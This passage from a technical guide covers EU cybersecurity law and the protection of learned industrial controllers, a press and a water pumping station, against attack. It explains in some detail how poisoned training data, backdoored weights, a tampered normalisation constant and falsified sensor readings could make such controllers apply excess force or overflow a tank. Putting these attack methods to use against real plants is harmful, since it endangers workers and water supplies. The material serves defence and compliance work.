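| 11 December 2027 | All other duties | Products placed on the market from that date, and older ones that undergo a substantial modification |

The European Commission announced in *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026) that the reporting duty had taken effect, as scheduled. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, does not change the relationship between the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act. A manufacturer that breaks the main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act risks a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

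### What needs protection in a learned controller

The manufacturer starts by assessing risk, considering how, where and for how long customers will use the product, and what needs protecting. It keeps this assessment up to date for as long as it supports the product. For a learned controller, the things to protect also include the network's weights (its adjustable numbers), the training data, the constants that rescale the network's inputs, and the channel through which new versions arrive.

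| Duty | Possible measure for the press |
|---|---|
| No known exploitable vulnerabilities at sale | Check the software that loads and runs the network against lists of known flaws |
| Secure default settings | Block remote changes to the network until the owner allows them |
| Protected integrity | Refuse weights, constants or force limits without the maker's valid signature |
| Protected confidentiality | Encrypt the weights and the production records |
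| Availability of essential functions | Keep pressing, or stop safely, when someone floods the network connection |
| Records of security-related activity | Log every change to the network and its constants |

The constants used to normalize a network's inputs are easy to overlook. Before a reading $x$ enters the network, software usually converts it to $z = (x - \mu)/\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the training data. Suppose $\mu$ is 500 kN, $\sigma$ is 100 kN, and the network has learned to hold a force of 600 kN, or $z = 1$. If an attacker changes $\sigma$ to 200 kN, a force of 600 kN gives $z = 0.5$, the value that 550 kN gave before the change. The network then raises the force until $z$ reaches 1 again, at 700 kN.

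One altered number in a settings file therefore acts much like a gain error in the sensor, although the sensor and the weights are intact. A check of the weights alone would miss the change, so the maker's digital signature has to cover the whole package. The maker signs the package with a secret key, and the press uses the matching public key to check that nobody has changed it. A valid signature does not show that the network works well, since a network trained on manipulated data gets one too. An old version with a known weakness also keeps its valid signature, so the press should block a return to such a version unless an engineer authorises it.

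The maker has to handle vulnerabilities throughout a support period that reflects how long the product is expected to be in use. This period must be at least five years, unless the product will be in use for less time than that. Each security update must stay available for at least ten years, or for the rest of the support period if that is longer. A press may well run for 20 years. To retrain its network in year 15, the maker needs the original training data, the training program and the simulator for the tests, and nobody can recover these from the weights.

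Under the Act, consumer products should install updates automatically by default. The European Union exempts products whose users would not reasonably expect automatic updates, especially in industrial settings where an update could interrupt operations. The press's owner can therefore wait for a pause in production, but the maker must still offer the update and announce the vulnerability without delay.

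### Reporting an attack

Manufacturers report through a single platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which passes the information to the national response teams. Markovic (2026), in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, reported on 14 September that the platform was live. ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) sets out the deadlines:

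| Report | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 24 hours of becoming aware |
| Notification with general information | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of becoming aware |
| Final report | Within 14 days of a fix | Within one month of the notification |

The manufacturer must also tell the affected users and, where necessary, explain how they can protect themselves. Micro and small enterprises have to meet the 24-hour deadline as well, but authorities cannot fine them for missing it.

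These reporting duties depend on the cause of a problem. The maker has nothing to report under these rules if the press uses too much force because its sensor is worn, but probably does if someone has changed $\sigma$. The finished parts look the same in either case, and a vulnerability counts as actively exploited only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it. A maker who suspects a worn sensor could therefore spend weeks replacing components before the 24-hour reporting period begins. A log of changes to the constants would show within minutes whether $\sigma$ had been changed.

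### Patching software and retraining a network

Suppose the press's update program accepts unsigned files. A programmer adds a signature check, tests the program and sends out a patch. The network's weights stay the same, so the earlier accuracy results should still hold.

A learned weakness is harder to remove than a coding error because there is no faulty line to correct. If a slight pattern in the thickness readings makes the network command 20% too much force, the maker has to retrain the network with examples of the pattern. Retraining can change every weight, so the maker then has to repeat the accuracy tests, the fault tests and any proofs. The repair can also make the network worse elsewhere, as happened with TaxiNet.

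The Cyber Resilience Act defines a vulnerability as any weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit, which seems broad enough to include learned weaknesses. The ban on selling products with known exploitable vulnerabilities is narrower, covering only those that an attacker could use effectively under practical conditions. An input pattern that a steel supplier could produce with an uneven coating would probably count as exploitable, but one that requires access to three sensors in a locked cabinet may not.

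The Act requires a remedy "without delay", but hurried retraining could make the press less safe. The maker can send a small program within days that caps the force for the affected sheets, then send the retrained and tested network weeks later. The final report is due within 14 days after a corrective or mitigating measure becomes available. The cap counts as such a measure, so the report will probably be due before the new network is ready.

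Where technically feasible, manufacturers must also keep security updates separate from changes in function. This is straightforward for most programs but awkward for a neural network, because both kinds of change alter the same weights. A manufacturer could retrain the network only to remove a security weakness and save other improvements for a later version, but it would then have to test two networks instead of one.

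### Article 15(5) and prEN 18282

Article 15(5) of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control AI-specific attacks. In May 2026 the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC sent a draft standard on such measures, prEN 18282, to their national members, such as DIN, for comment.

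| Threat | Meaning in the draft | Example for the press |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Manipulation of training data | False force records from one customer |
| Model poisoning | Manipulation of the weights, the training process or a pre-trained component | A purchased network with a hidden response to one rare reading |
| Adversarial example | A small change in the input that causes very different, unwanted behaviour | A slight pattern in the thickness readings |
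| Confidentiality attack | Extraction of sensitive information or of the model | A competitor reconstructs a customer's production settings |
| Model flaw | An exploitable weakness in the model's design or settings | No upper limit on the commanded force |

Data poisoning is a particular risk for a maker who retrains a neural network on customers' records. If 200 presses each send the same number of records, one press contributes only 0.5% of the data, and false records from it may barely change the average error. But if it is the only press that forms 8 mm steel, it supplies everything the neural network learns about 8 mm steel. The maker therefore has to check the data separately for each material and thickness, ideally against measurements that cannot be altered through the customer's computer network.

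Ordinary tests are also unlikely to reveal a hidden response. If an attacker chose a reading because it is rare, the 59 random days used to declare the gas pressure controller's accuracy would almost certainly not include it.

For each threat, prEN 18282 has separate clauses on how to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control it. Other clauses cover tests for poisoning and adversarial examples, acceptance criteria, and events that call for retesting. Testers have to state what they assume the attacker knows, because an attacker with a copy of the weights can calculate which small change to the input does the most harm, while one without it has to guess or try many inputs. A claim that a network "resists adversarial examples" therefore means little unless it states this assumption and the permitted size of the change.

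The draft also describes an attack in which a model file contains hidden code that runs when a computer loads it. This is an ordinary software problem inside a learned component, and retraining would not solve it. The maker can avoid it by using a file format that stores only numbers.

The draft covers only threats specific to AI and leaves passwords, networks and operating systems to other standards. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, a provider may use another measure and justify it in the technical documentation. CEN and CENELEC state that no set of measures can eliminate every risk. The listed publication date is January 2027, but the text may still change.

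### When compliance with one law counts for the other

The gas pressure controller can fall under both laws, as a high-risk AI system and as a connected product. Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act spares its maker from proving the same thing twice. The controller counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 if three conditions hold:

1. The product meets the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements.
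2. The maker's procedures for handling vulnerabilities meet them too.
3. The EU declaration of conformity, the document in which the maker takes responsibility for compliance, demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 requires.

The third condition requires the maker to consider attacks on the neural network itself. According to the preamble, the risk assessment should cover data poisoning and adversarial attacks, so an assessment limited to passwords and encryption would not be enough. Article 12 does not change the accuracy and robustness requirements, which still matter because a controller that is hard to attack could still hold the wrong pressure.

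The maker generally follows the AI Act's assessment procedure for both laws. Stricter rules can apply to products on the Cyber Resilience Act's lists of important or critical products, which include firewalls and some security chips. Industrial controllers are not on those lists, and containing a listed chip does not by itself put a press on them.

This arrangement no longer fits machinery, because Article 15 of the AI Act has not applied directly to machines since July 2026. For a press, compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act therefore cannot count towards any requirement in the AI Act. A network that performs a safety function in a press can still be high-risk, but its AI-specific duties will come from the planned delegated acts under the Machinery Regulation. It is not yet clear whether these will contain a provision like Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act. Article 12 also requires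 high-risk products to follow the AI Act's assessment procedure, which does not apply directly to machines either, so press makers will need guidance on which procedure to follow.

The European Union lets makers of machines with high-risk AI rely on harmonised standards written for the AI Act until the Machinery Regulation has its own. A press maker could therefore use prEN 18282 once it is final and listed in the Official Journal, even though Article 15(5) does not bind the press directly.

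### The Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces a directive from 2006 and applies from 20 January 2027. Its health and safety requirements include three that matter for learned controllers:

- **Protection against corruption.** Connecting another device must not make the machine dangerous. The maker has to identify the software and data that safety depends on and protect them against accidental and deliberate changes. The machine must record interventions in its software.
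- **Safe control systems.** The controls must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard, and a fault in their hardware or logic must not create one. A log of the safety software versions has to cover five years after each upload.
- **Limits on self-evolving behaviour.** A machine that changes its own behaviour must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at any time. The maker has to enable recording of safety-related decisions, with the data kept for a year.

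A controller that learns from every sheet may adjust the force within set limits, but it must not extend the stroke of the press beyond its defined space or weaken the rule that stops the press when a hand breaks a light beam.

The Regulation also requires an outside assessment for six categories of product. The European Parliament's summary of the law lists among them safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". If the maker replaces the light curtain with a camera network that recognises hands, and that network keeps learning in the factory, it clearly belongs in this category. If the maker freezes the network before delivery, the answer is less certain, because the Regulation's definitions do not cover "self-evolving". The term could mean behaviour that changes during use, or any behaviour that comes from machine learning. A cautious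 maker would plan for an outside assessment in both cases. The force controller does not perform a safety function, so it falls outside this category under either reading, as long as the light curtain works independently of it.

### Zones, conduits and security levels

Neither law specifies how to arrange the computers in a factory. Many engineers use IEC 62443, an international series of standards on the security of industrial control systems. It divides a plant into zones, which are groups of equipment with the same security needs, and conduits, which are the connections between zones. Each conduit carries only the traffic that the zones require.

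The press could have one zone for the light curtain and its stop relay, and another for the learned controller. The maker's update server and the factory's office computers would each have their own zone. A conduit from the server to the controller would carry signed packages. The safety zone would send its status to the controller but accept no commands from it. An attacker who took over the controller could then ruin parts, but could not switch off the light curtain through the network.

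The engineer gives each zone and conduit a target security level, which describes the attacker it should withstand:

| Security level | Protection against |
|---|---|
| 1 | Careless or accidental misuse |
| 2 | Deliberate attacks with simple means, few resources and general skills |
| 3 | Sophisticated attacks with moderate resources and knowledge of industrial control |
| 4 | Sophisticated attacks with extensive resources and strong motivation |

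Each of the seven groups of requirements, such as integrity, confidentiality and availability, can have a different level. The controller's zone might need level 3 for integrity, because altered constants can damage the press, but only level 1 for confidentiality if the production records are not sensitive. The standard also distinguishes the level a component can provide from the level the installation achieves. For example, a controller capable of level 3 offers little protection if the factory displays its password beside the screen.

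Security levels resemble the safety integrity levels (SILs) of IEC 61508, but they contain no failure rates. A million hours without a break-in do not show that the next hour will be safe, because an attacker can choose when to act. The two standards also protect against different things. A SIL 3 light curtain can be easy to disable if its maintenance port is open. The neural network in a controller rated at security level 3 can still press too hard without any attack.

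### A retrained model for 200 presses

In March 2028 the press maker wants to send a retrained network to 200 installed presses so that they form a harder steel with fewer rejected parts. It sold all 200 presses after the Machinery Regulation began to apply, 120 before 11 December 2027 and 80 afterwards.

The maker first has to find out whether the update is a substantial modification. The two laws that apply directly use different tests:

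| Law | Test | Same steels, same force limits | New steel that needs more force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | The change affects compliance with the security requirements or alters the intended purpose | Probably not | Yes, if the original purpose excluded this steel |
| Machinery Regulation | The maker did not foresee or plan the change, it adds a hazard or increases a risk, and the machine needs new protective measures of certain kinds | No | Yes, if unplanned and the press needs, for example, a stronger frame |

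The first answer matters most for the 120 older presses. Until now, the maker only had to report attacks on them. If the update changes their intended purpose, the whole Cyber Resilience Act applies to them, including the risk assessment and the support period. The maker can avoid some of this uncertainty by describing the expected range of steels and the yearly retraining in the original documents. The AI Act adds no direct test here because the product is a machine.

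The maker then tests the new network on fresh runs, with and without sensor faults, and compares it with the old one on the same cases. It also checks the new training records for signs of poisoning. It signs a package containing the weights, the constants, the force limits, a version number and a list of the hardware versions the package suits.

That list can prevent an expensive mistake. Suppose 20 of the 200 presses have an older force sensor with a different scale. If the maker tries the update on five presses picked at random, the chance that none of them has the older sensor is

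$$\frac{180 \cdot 179 \cdot 178 \cdot 177 \cdot 176}{200 \cdot 199 \cdot 198 \cdot 197 \cdot 196} \approx 0.59.$$

The trial would miss the problem more often than not, and the next stage would send the wrong constants to 20 presses. The maker should instead try the update on at least one press of every hardware version, then on a few dozen presses, and then on the rest. If it went to all 200 at once, one bad package would be a common cause of failure in every customer's factory.

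Each owner approves the update and installs it between shifts. The press checks the update's signature, keeps the old network as a backup and runs a few test sheets at low force. A worker confirms that the light curtain still stops the press. The press logs the new version, and the maker adds the test results to its technical file and updates the risk assessment.

Suppose that on Monday at 9:00 the maker finds proof that someone has used a flaw in the update program to change the constants on one press. The maker has to stop the rollout, send an early warning by Tuesday at 9:00 and a fuller notification by Thursday at 9:00, and inform the affected customers. These duties apply to the older presses too. A patch closes the flaw, and resetting the constants to their correct values restores the force. The network needs no retraining unless records from the altered press have already gone into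 the next training set.

### Overlapping duties

Machine makers complain that several laws demand nearly the same evidence. Before July 2026, the maker of a press with a camera network for safety faced the Machinery Regulation, the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act, which all require protection against manipulation but use different terms and procedures. The European Union acknowledged in the preamble to its July amendment that the first two might overlap, and cited the need for simpler rules as a reason to move machinery out of the AI Act's direct requirements.

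Safety specialists reply that the hazards have not become simpler. EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks, stresses in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the amendment is meant to reorganise the duties, not remove them. A maker should no longer need separate assessments for the AI component and the complete machine. But EUROGIP warns that the level of protection will depend on what the delegated acts contain and how they adapt the AI requirements to machines. Until then, the existing health and safety requirements apply in full.

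The complaint about duplicate paperwork is justified, but the underlying tests are not redundant. A signature check protects the press from a forged network, while a fault test shows how the genuine network responds to a broken sensor. The maker should be able to use one set of test results for several laws, and the Cyber Resilience Act already lets some makers include the cybersecurity assessment in a risk assessment required by another law.

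The July amendment does not remove the overlap between the Cyber Resilience Act and the Machinery Regulation. According to the Cyber Resilience Act's preamble, complying with the Act could make it easier to meet the machinery rules on control systems and protection against corruption, but the manufacturer must demonstrate this. The Commission can limit the Act's application to products whose own rules protect them at least as well. For machines, this would make sense only if the delegated acts turn out to be as strict on updates and vulnerabilities as the requirements of the Act they would replace.

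## Falsified measurements: attack tests and guidance for plant operators

The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to protect a controller's software, but a controller with intact software can still do harm if someone feeds it false readings. It processes a falsified tank level the same way as a real one. Plant operators need to know how much damage false readings can do, and how quickly they can detect them and recover.

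### Why random tests do not cover attacks

An attacker who can alter readings picks the most damaging values, can change several sensors together, and can wait until the plant is vulnerable, such as when a tank is almost full. A worn thermometer drifts regardless of the harm it causes, and other sensors usually don't drift at the same time.

Suppose a controller uses the average of 16 thermometers, each wrong by up to 1 °C. If the errors are independent and all values in that range are equally likely, they mostly cancel, and the average is typically off by about 0.14 °C. The chance that it is off by 0.9 °C or more is about 3 in $10^{15}$. An attacker who raises all 16 readings by 1 °C makes the average wrong by 1 °C on the first attempt.

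No realistic number of random tests would include that case, so a random-fault test cannot establish an upper limit on the effect of an attack. The 59 runs for the gas pressure controller have the same limitation, because an attacker does not choose days at random.

The timing of an attack also seems to matter. Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, tested a learned program that relieves overloaded lines in a small simulated power grid. With random errors in its readings, the program mostly kept the grid running for more than 90% of the usual time. An attacker that altered the readings at every step, by up to 10%, did no more damage than the random errors. But an attacker that learned when to strike and what to change cut the grid's survival to less than 30% of the usual time. This attacker could also replace readings with zero or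 a very large number, so timing explains only part of the difference.

### Attacks on wind turbines and a power grid

In *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control*, Quick, Nilsen and colleagues (2026) simulated two wind turbines, one behind the other. Turning the front turbine slightly out of the wind reduces its power but steers its wake away from the rear one, which can raise their combined power. A learned controller adjusted both turbines every ten seconds.

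The simulated attacker saw the true state of the turbines and could falsify wind speed by up to 4 m/s, wind direction by 10°, turbine angle by 20° and power by 0.5 MW. One controller had trained with random errors that included constant biases up to the same limits. Under the worst attack, it produced 39% less power than turbines that always face the wind. In one attack, it commanded angles so extreme that they would probably have broken a real turbine. A controller trained against a series of attackers produced 7.9% more power than turbines that always face the wind, even in its worst case.

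The 7.9% is not a guaranteed minimum, because a new attacker trained against the final controller might do more damage. In the same training series, attackers usually beat the controllers they had trained against. Quick and colleagues also expect other training runs to give different results. The wind had no turbulence and blew at only 6 to 7 m/s, so a false reading of 4 m/s was a very large error.

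*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) compares random measurement errors with attacks of the same size on simulated robots. The attacker does not know how the controller works. On a driving task, training with disturbed readings cut the safety cost under random errors from 48 to between 0.1 and 15. Under attack, the same controllers had safety costs of 65 to 72, at least four times as high.

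Chung and Zhang (2026), in *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, gave their attacker full knowledge of the controller. They simulated a local grid with 123 connection points, where the controller sets batteries, solar inverters and other equipment to keep voltages within 5% of nominal. The attacker could change each voltage reading by up to 0.1, apparently 10% of the nominal voltage. Without an attack, the ordinary controller broke the voltage limits 650 times over 1,200 time steps. The table shows the violations under two attacks, one calculated in a single step and one refined repeatedly.

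| Training | Single-step attack | Refined attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3,000 | 5,437 |
| Against single-step attacks | 0 | 257 |
| Against refined attacks | 0 | 0 |

The refined attack caused more violations than the single-step attack, with smaller changes to the readings. It pushed only 44% of the altered readings to the permitted maximum, compared with 92% for the single-step attack, so a limit on the size of an error is a poor guide to the harm it can do. Chung and Zhang did not test random errors of the same size.

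### Training against the worst case

Worst-case training, also called adversarial training, looks for the most harmful false readings within a set limit and trains the controller on them. If $s$ is the true state, $\delta$ the falsification and $\epsilon$ its largest permitted size, the aim is

$$\max_\pi\; \min_{\lVert\delta_t\rVert \le \epsilon}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, \pi(s_t + \delta_t))\right].$$

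The inner minimum is too hard to compute exactly, so training uses the strongest attack a program can find. The result therefore depends on how good that program is.

A controller designed to handle false readings has to rely less on its readings, which can make it less accurate when they are correct. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) compared six robust training methods on simulated walking and running robots. The table shows the method with the highest reward in normal conditions alongside the paper's own method, Advis, which had the highest reward under the worst attack.

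| Robot | Best normal reward | Same method, worst attack | Advis, normal | Advis, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5,666 | −89 | 4,781 | 4,111 |
| Hopper | 3,555 | 1,129 | 2,600 | 1,569 |
| Walker2d | 6,403 | 185 | 4,627 | 2,155 |

Advis's normal reward was 16 to 28% below the best. The reduction caused by robust training could be larger or smaller, because the comparison does not include a controller without any defence.

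Training against refined attacks slightly improved the voltage controller's average score without an attack, from −7.11 to −6.73. But the ordinary controller was already breaking voltage limits in normal operation, so the attacks may have helped simply by adding variety to the training. The wind controllers generally performed worse with correct readings over successive rounds of training, and one effectively lost the ability to work without an attacker. An operator should therefore ask for the accuracy with correct readings before and after robust training.

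The number of attackers in a test also matters. Andam and colleagues trained 2,328 attackers against each controller, whereas earlier work typically used 30 to 200. The settings that produced the strongest attackers against one controller were often weak against another. A supplier who tests a new controller only with attackers from earlier tests could easily overstate its robustness.

### Certified bounds

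A certified bound is a mathematical guarantee that covers every falsification up to a given size, including ones that no test has tried. Interval proofs like those for ACAS Xu provide such guarantees for a finished network. A designer can also build a limit on sensitivity into the network from the start. If its Lipschitz constant is $L$, then

$$\lvert \pi(x + \delta) - \pi(x) \rvert \le L\,\lvert \delta \rvert.$$

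A pump controller with a Lipschitz constant of $L = 2$ percentage points of speed per centimetre can change its command by at most 10 percentage points when someone falsifies the water level by 5 cm. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that certifying such a bound takes no more computation than running the network once.

The same limit slows the response to real changes. If the water really falls by 5 cm, the controller can raise the pump speed by only 10 points. *Neural-ESO* (2026) gives an example of this drawback in a position-tracking task. Lowering $L$ from 1.0 to 0.5 increased the mean error in normal conditions from 0.37 to 0.71 cm, but reduced it in unfamiliar conditions from 1.53 to 0.63 cm. At 0.2, the network responded too slowly to do well in either. These tests did not include an attacker.

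In *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026) certified the whole closed loop of a simulated pendulum rather than just single commands. They trained a small network together with a proof that limits the effect of disturbances of up to 10% of the motor's maximum torque. The certified set of starting states was 78 times as large as with an older method, but their method took 32 minutes instead of two seconds. The proof covers disturbances at the motor but not false sensor readings.

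Like the ACAS Xu proofs, these guarantees hold only up to an assumed limit. An attacker who can write any number into the data can exceed that limit, so the plant itself has to enforce it, for instance by rejecting a level reading that differs from a second gauge's by more than 5 cm.

### The joint guidance of December 2025

On 3 December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries issued guidance for operators of critical infrastructure who want to use AI in operational technology, the computers and networks that run physical equipment. The lead authors were the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC). CISA and ASD's ACSC's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is voluntary and has four principles:

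1. **Understand AI**, including its particular risks and the training that staff need.
2. **Consider whether AI suits the plant**, and whether an established technology would do the job.
3. **Set up governance and testing**, with clear responsibilities.
4. **Build in oversight and fail-safe operation**, and add AI to the plans for handling incidents.

| Subject | Advice | What the operator still has to decide |
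|---|---|---|
| Testing | Start on separate test equipment, move to realistic systems with real hardware, and only then test in production | How many tests, and what counts as a pass |
| Human oversight | Limit AI's active control of equipment without a person involved | How quickly a person must respond |
| Fail-safe operation | Return to conventional automation or manual control when outputs fall below a threshold | The threshold and the time allowed for switching |
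| Data | Control who can see and change plant data, and send data out without giving the AI permanent access to the plant's network | How much wrong or missing data is acceptable |
| Suppliers | Require a list of software components, notice of signs that the AI can act improperly, and a way to switch AI features off | The deadline for that notice |

The advice on human oversight is the hardest to apply to a learned controller. A controller that acts every five minutes issues 288 commands a day, and an operator who has to approve each one will soon stop reading them. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that problems with active control can escalate before operators notice. They suggest bringing in a person at defined points, such as when a value crosses a safety threshold or another sensor gives a conflicting reading, which is more practical than approving every command.

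The numbers in the guidance come from a fictional project for predicting generator failures, with targets such as 25% less downtime. The guidance gives no limits for a controller under attack. It advises operators to define a known good state and to know when to restore a system from a backup, but does not explain how to prove that a restored model is the approved one.

### Requirements for a pumping station

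Cyber-resilience can be tested once its requirements include limits and times. For example, a station might pump water into a tank that supplies a town, with a learned controller setting the pump speed every five minutes to save electricity. This use is plausible because in *Gym4ReaL* (2025), a set of simulated control tasks, a learned pump controller kept a town's water network more resilient than ordinary tank-level rules did.

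The tank has a floor area of 500 m² and overflows at 5 m. The level normally stays between 2.5 and 4.5 m, and the lowest metre is a reserve for firefighting. The pumps deliver up to 400 m³ an hour. The town uses 100 m³ an hour at night and 300 at peak times.

If a false reading makes the tank look empty at night, the pumps may run at full power. The level then rises by $(400 - 100)/500 = 0.6$ m an hour, and a tank at 4.5 m overflows after 50 minutes. If a false reading makes the tank look full at a peak time, the pumps may stop. The level then falls at the same rate, and a tank at 2.5 m reaches the reserve after two and a half hours. The operator therefore has 50 minutes to detect the attack and regain control.

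| Entry | Requirement for the station |
|---|---|
| Time to detect | Alarm within 15 minutes of the level reading becoming more than 10 cm wrong |
| Output limits under attack | Float switches stop the pumps at 4.9 m and start them at 1.2 m, whatever the controller commands; at most four starts per pump per hour |
| Essential function | Water for all customers at a pressure of at least 20 m of water column (about 2 bar), with the firefighting reserve intact |
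| Time to recover | Simple level control within 5 minutes of the alarm; learned control only after 24 hours within all limits |
| Proof of the restored model | File fingerprint matches the approved one, and the model gives the stored commands for 200 test cases |

With these times, the tank stays below the overflow. When the error passes 10 cm, the true level may already be 4.6 m. Another 20 minutes of full pumping adds 20 cm, which leaves the level 20 cm below the overflow.

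The station can detect the error by calculating the level from the water flowing in and out, but an attacker who falsifies the flow readings to match would pass this check. A second level gauge with its own cable and display is harder to falsify. The simple level control that serves as the backup should use that gauge as well, or it would act on the same false reading. The same problem could affect the design in Zhang (2026), *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, where a learned grid controller hands over to a conventional one when its uncertainty gets too high. The handover protects the grid from false data only if the uncertainty rises and the conventional controller has better data.

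The 24-hour condition is there because a plant can appear to have recovered before it has. Dursunoglu and Dursunoglu (2026), in *Compound Environmental Operating Stress and Cyber-Induced Pump Disruption in Water Distribution Networks*, simulated 192 pump stoppages in two water networks. Customers' full supply returned after every stoppage. In 129 cases, pressures also returned to within 0.5 m of their values in an identical run without the stoppage and stayed there for an hour, but in 65 of these they later moved outside that range again. Some of these later deviations may be harmless, for example if the pumps switch on at different times than before. A real station has no undisturbed run for comparison, so its requirement has to use fixed limits.

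The simulations also show why each station needs its own times. In the smaller network, a four-hour stoppage left nobody without water. Without countermeasures, a twelve-hour stoppage left an average of 819 m³ of demand unmet, and shortening the stoppage to six hours reduced the shortfall to 68 m³. In the larger network, even twelve hours caused no shortage. Tjhay and colleagues measure recovery differently, as the time from the lowest reward after an attack to the highest reward that follows. This is useful for comparing controllers, but the highest reward may still be too low, so an operator also needs to define a minimum level that counts as recovered.

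The fingerprint in the last entry is a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file that changes if even one weight changes. Staff should calculate it on a clean computer, over the weights, the input constants and the limits together, and compare the result with a copy of the hash kept offline. As with the press, a valid signature is not enough, because outdated versions still have valid signatures. Staff then run the 200 test cases to check that the software around the model works as before.

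Neither check helps if the model was already dangerous when it was approved. *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis* (2026) shows that altering the data before engineers build a controller can make the controller destabilise the plant, even if the attacker doesn't know the design method. Staff would then restore a dangerous model, so the utility also needs protected copies of the training data.

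### Are attacks on models the main danger?

A utility with a small security budget could object that it has more urgent problems. Someone who can falsify readings from several sensors is already inside the plant's network and may have easier ways to do harm, such as switching off the pumps. A robust model won't prevent that if nobody monitors the network.

An attack in November 2023 on a water booster station in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, supports this view. Attackers took over an internet-connected controller, and staff switched to manual operation. The controller was a conventional one, and in its alert at the time CISA pointed to poor password security and the connection to the internet. The attacks on learned controllers described above all took place in simulations. Tjhay and colleagues concentrate on false readings partly because they assume that strong security protects the commands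 to the equipment, an assumption that fails on a badly monitored network.

Better monitoring would not remove the threat to models. Tjhay and colleagues cite research in which the usual consistency check on grid measurements could not detect changes of up to 10%. An attacker might also have access to the sensor data, for instance through a supplier's data service, but not to the pumps. Operators would notice a stopped pump, but they could miss a controller that slowly drains a tank on false readings, because every screen can look normal.

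None of these studies estimates how often either kind of attack happens, so they don't show which risk is larger. The order of spending for the pumping station is still fairly clear. Secure passwords, network monitoring, a second gauge and float switches come first, because they cost little compared with a new controller and help against both kinds of attack. Worst-case training makes sense after that, if simulated attacks still push the water level or pressure outside its limits.
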